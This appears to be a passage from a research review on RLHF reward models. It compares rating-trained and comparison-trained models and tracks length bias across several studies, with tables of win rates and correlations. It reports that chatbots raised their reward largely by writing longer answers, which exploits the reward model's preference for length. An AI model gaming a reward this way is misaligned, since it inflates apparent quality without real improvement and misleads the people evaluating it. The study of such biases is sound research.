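Bansal and colleagues varied the format of both the training labels and the final evaluation. They trained one reward model on GPT-3.5-Turbo's ratings and another on its comparisons. For each of 553 new prompts, Alpaca-7B generated 64 answers, and each reward model picked the one it scored highest. People and GPT-3.5-Turbo then judged the chosen answers against those of DaVinci-003, an OpenAI model, using both ratings and comparisons. Ties counted as half a win.

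When people compared the answers, a random Alpaca-7B answer had a win rate of 33.9%. The ratings-trained reward model raised this to 39.2% and the comparison-trained one to 45.1%. When people rated the answers, the gains were 5.0 points for the ratings-trained model and 4.3 for the comparison-trained one. Each reward model did better in the format it was trained on, but the ratings-trained model's lead under ratings was 0.7 points, far less than the sampling error.

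The pattern was clearer when the researchers used GPT-3.5-Turbo as the judge and RoBERTa-Large, a smaller language model, as the reward model. They also trained a version on ratings converted to preferences.

| Labels and loss | Win rate when rated | Win rate when compared |
|---|---|---|
| Ratings, squared error | 47.7% | 43.9% |
| Ratings converted to preferences, Bradley-Terry | 46.0% | 45.0% |
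| Comparisons, Bradley-Terry | 42.0% | 47.3% |

The first two rows differ only in how the reward model used the ratings, and their win rates differ by less than 2 points. The last two rows use the same loss but different labels, and their win rates differ by 4.0 and 2.3 points. The labels therefore seem to matter more than the loss, although each win rate has a standard error of up to 2 points.

Length could explain this result if the comparison-trained model chose longer answers and the judge rewarded them more in comparisons than in ratings. Bansal and colleagues do not report how long the chosen answers were. The training data showed no preference for longer answers, which counts slightly against this explanation. The judge may instead have applied the same standards in training and evaluation. Its two prompts differed in more than format, and a reward model could learn the effects of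 those differences as easily as a preference for length. Counting the words in the chosen answers would be an easy first check on the length explanation.

### Length in Bradley-Terry reward models

The best-known evidence that reward models favour length comes only from Bradley-Terry models. In *A Long Way to Go*, Singhal, Xu and colleagues (2023) trained these models on three sets of preferences. WebGPT has human judgements of long answers to questions, Stack has technical answers ranked by upvotes, and RLCD has assistant conversations with preferences generated by a language model. The researchers then had a chatbot write eight answers to each prompt and calculated the correlation between length and reward within each set of eight.

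| | WebGPT | Stack | RLCD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pairs in which the longer answer was preferred | 55.7% | 59.6% | 63.1% |
| Correlation between length and reward | 0.72 | 0.55 | 0.67 |
| The same after balancing the data | −0.13 | −0.09 | 0.62 |
| Reward model's accuracy | 61.5% | 70% | 80% |
| The same after balancing the data | 52.6% | 61.9% | 73.1% |
| Average tokens per answer before PPO | 100 | 203 | 59 |
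| Average tokens per answer after PPO | 230 | 257 | 94 |

The WebGPT data favoured longer answers only slightly, yet length accounted for about half of the variation in reward among answers to the same prompt (the correlation was 0.72, and 0.72² is 0.52). Because the correlation is within prompts, differences between prompts, such as those between essay questions and quick factual ones, can't have produced it. A Bradley-Terry model can evidently learn to reward length even when the prompt's contribution cancels out.

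Singhal and colleagues traced this to a small set of easy training pairs. The reward models' predictions had low confidence on most pairs. Their high-confidence predictions mostly favoured the longer answer, as did most of their high-confidence mistakes. When quality is hard to learn, a model may rely on length because little else in the data is as easy to detect. A regression model might do the same with noisy ratings, but the researchers did not train one.

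To balance the data, they removed pairs until the preferred answer was longer by a given amount as often as it was shorter by that amount. In the length-only model described above, this would make b exactly zero. Balancing nearly removed the correlation on WebGPT and Stack but lowered accuracy by 8 or 9 points. On RLCD the correlation barely changed, presumably because the reward model scored answers higher for other features that long answers tend to have. Some of those features may have been real improvements, such as useful detail.

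The researchers got better accuracy with a different remedy. They added pairs in which a rejected answer to the right prompt ranked above a preferred answer to some other prompt, which trained the model to account for relevance. The correlations fell to between 0.35 and 0.43, and accuracy stayed the same or rose slightly.

The chatbots trained with these reward models improved largely by writing more. When Singhal and colleagues compared answers of similar length from before and after PPO, the gain in reward was only 2% of the total gain on WebGPT, 27% on RLCD and 53% on Stack. They also replaced the reward model with a formula that measured only how close an answer was to a target length. Chatbots trained with this formula won 56% of comparisons against the original chatbot on WebGPT, 59% on Stack and 64% on RLCD, while those trained with the real reward models won 58%, 58% and 63%.

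The judges in that test were OpenAI models, and the researchers concede that these may have favoured length. But they did not reward length alone. Picking the longest of eight answers from the original chatbot produced longer text than the length formula on the WebGPT and RLCD datasets, but won only 48% and 52% of the time. The formula's success probably also depended on a penalty for drifting too far from the original chatbot's style, because without that penalty its win rates on those datasets fell to 53% and 51%.

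### Newer reward models

Singhal and colleagues' results no longer describe the leading reward models. In *One Bias After Another*, Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) tested five of these models on school maths problems. Each problem had a wrong answer (about 184 words), a correct answer (about 171 words) and a wordier version of the correct answer (about 477 words). A reward model with no length bias should prefer the correct answer to the wrong one equally often, whether the correct answer is the short version or the wordy one.

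All five models failed this test, but in different directions. An older model based on DeBERTa chose no better than chance when the answers were of ordinary length, but usually preferred the correct answer when it was wordy. Several newer models were less likely to prefer the correct answer when it was wordy. Their developers had curated the training data to remove the preference for verbosity, and Fein and colleagues think the developers overcorrected. The rewriting may also have introduced mistakes, which would justify some of the lower scores.

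One of the newer models, Skywork-Llama-8B, also shows why pooled correlations can mislead. Its rewards had a correlation of 0.27 with length across the varied prompts of RewardBench 2, even though Fein and colleagues count it among the models that penalise verbosity. A model can penalise verbosity and still show this correlation if prompts that call for long answers tend to get higher scores. In a Bradley-Terry model, the average score for a prompt is also partly arbitrary, because a(x) cancels in training and so the data do not determine it. Only correlations among answers to the same prompt are informative about such a model. Across the five reward models, these same-prompt correlations averaged 0.10 in absolute value on AlpacaEval prompts, far below Singhal and colleagues' figures, though the prompts and chatbots were different.

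Fein and colleagues reduced the length bias without retraining. They averaged a reward model's internal state over the wordy correct answers, subtracted the average for the concise ones, and removed the resulting direction from the model's calculations. The average correlation on AlpacaEval prompts fell to 0.04. This did not hurt accuracy when the reward models picked the best of 64 answers to maths problems, where it rose from 62.1% to 62.8%.

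The paper does not sort its five models by training loss. Other recent work on length bias also starts from comparisons. *Beyond Reward Hacking* (2025) tries to remove the bias from a reward model trained on pairs of preferred and rejected answers. *Debiasing Reward Models via Causally Motivated Inference-Time Intervention* (2026) calls the Bradley-Terry model the usual formulation, and corrects for character count and features such as exclamation marks. *Bias Fitting to Mitigate Length Bias of Reward Model in RLHF* (2025) questions whether reward should be uncorrelated with length, since people often prefer thorough answers and sometimes ask for them.

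Fein and colleagues' test could be used to compare the formats even though their scores are in different units, because it depends only on which answer gets the higher score. NVIDIA has released both its ratings and its comparisons, so a researcher could train one reward model on the helpfulness ratings, a second on the comparisons, and a third on the ratings converted to preferences, all from the same starting model. The researcher could then measure how much each model's accuracy changes when the correct answer becomes wordier. A difference between the second and third models would come from the labels, while a difference between the first and third, which share the same ratings, would come mostly from the loss. The annotators' rule about preferring shorter answers would still affect the second model, so a fair test would also need new comparisons collected without that rule.
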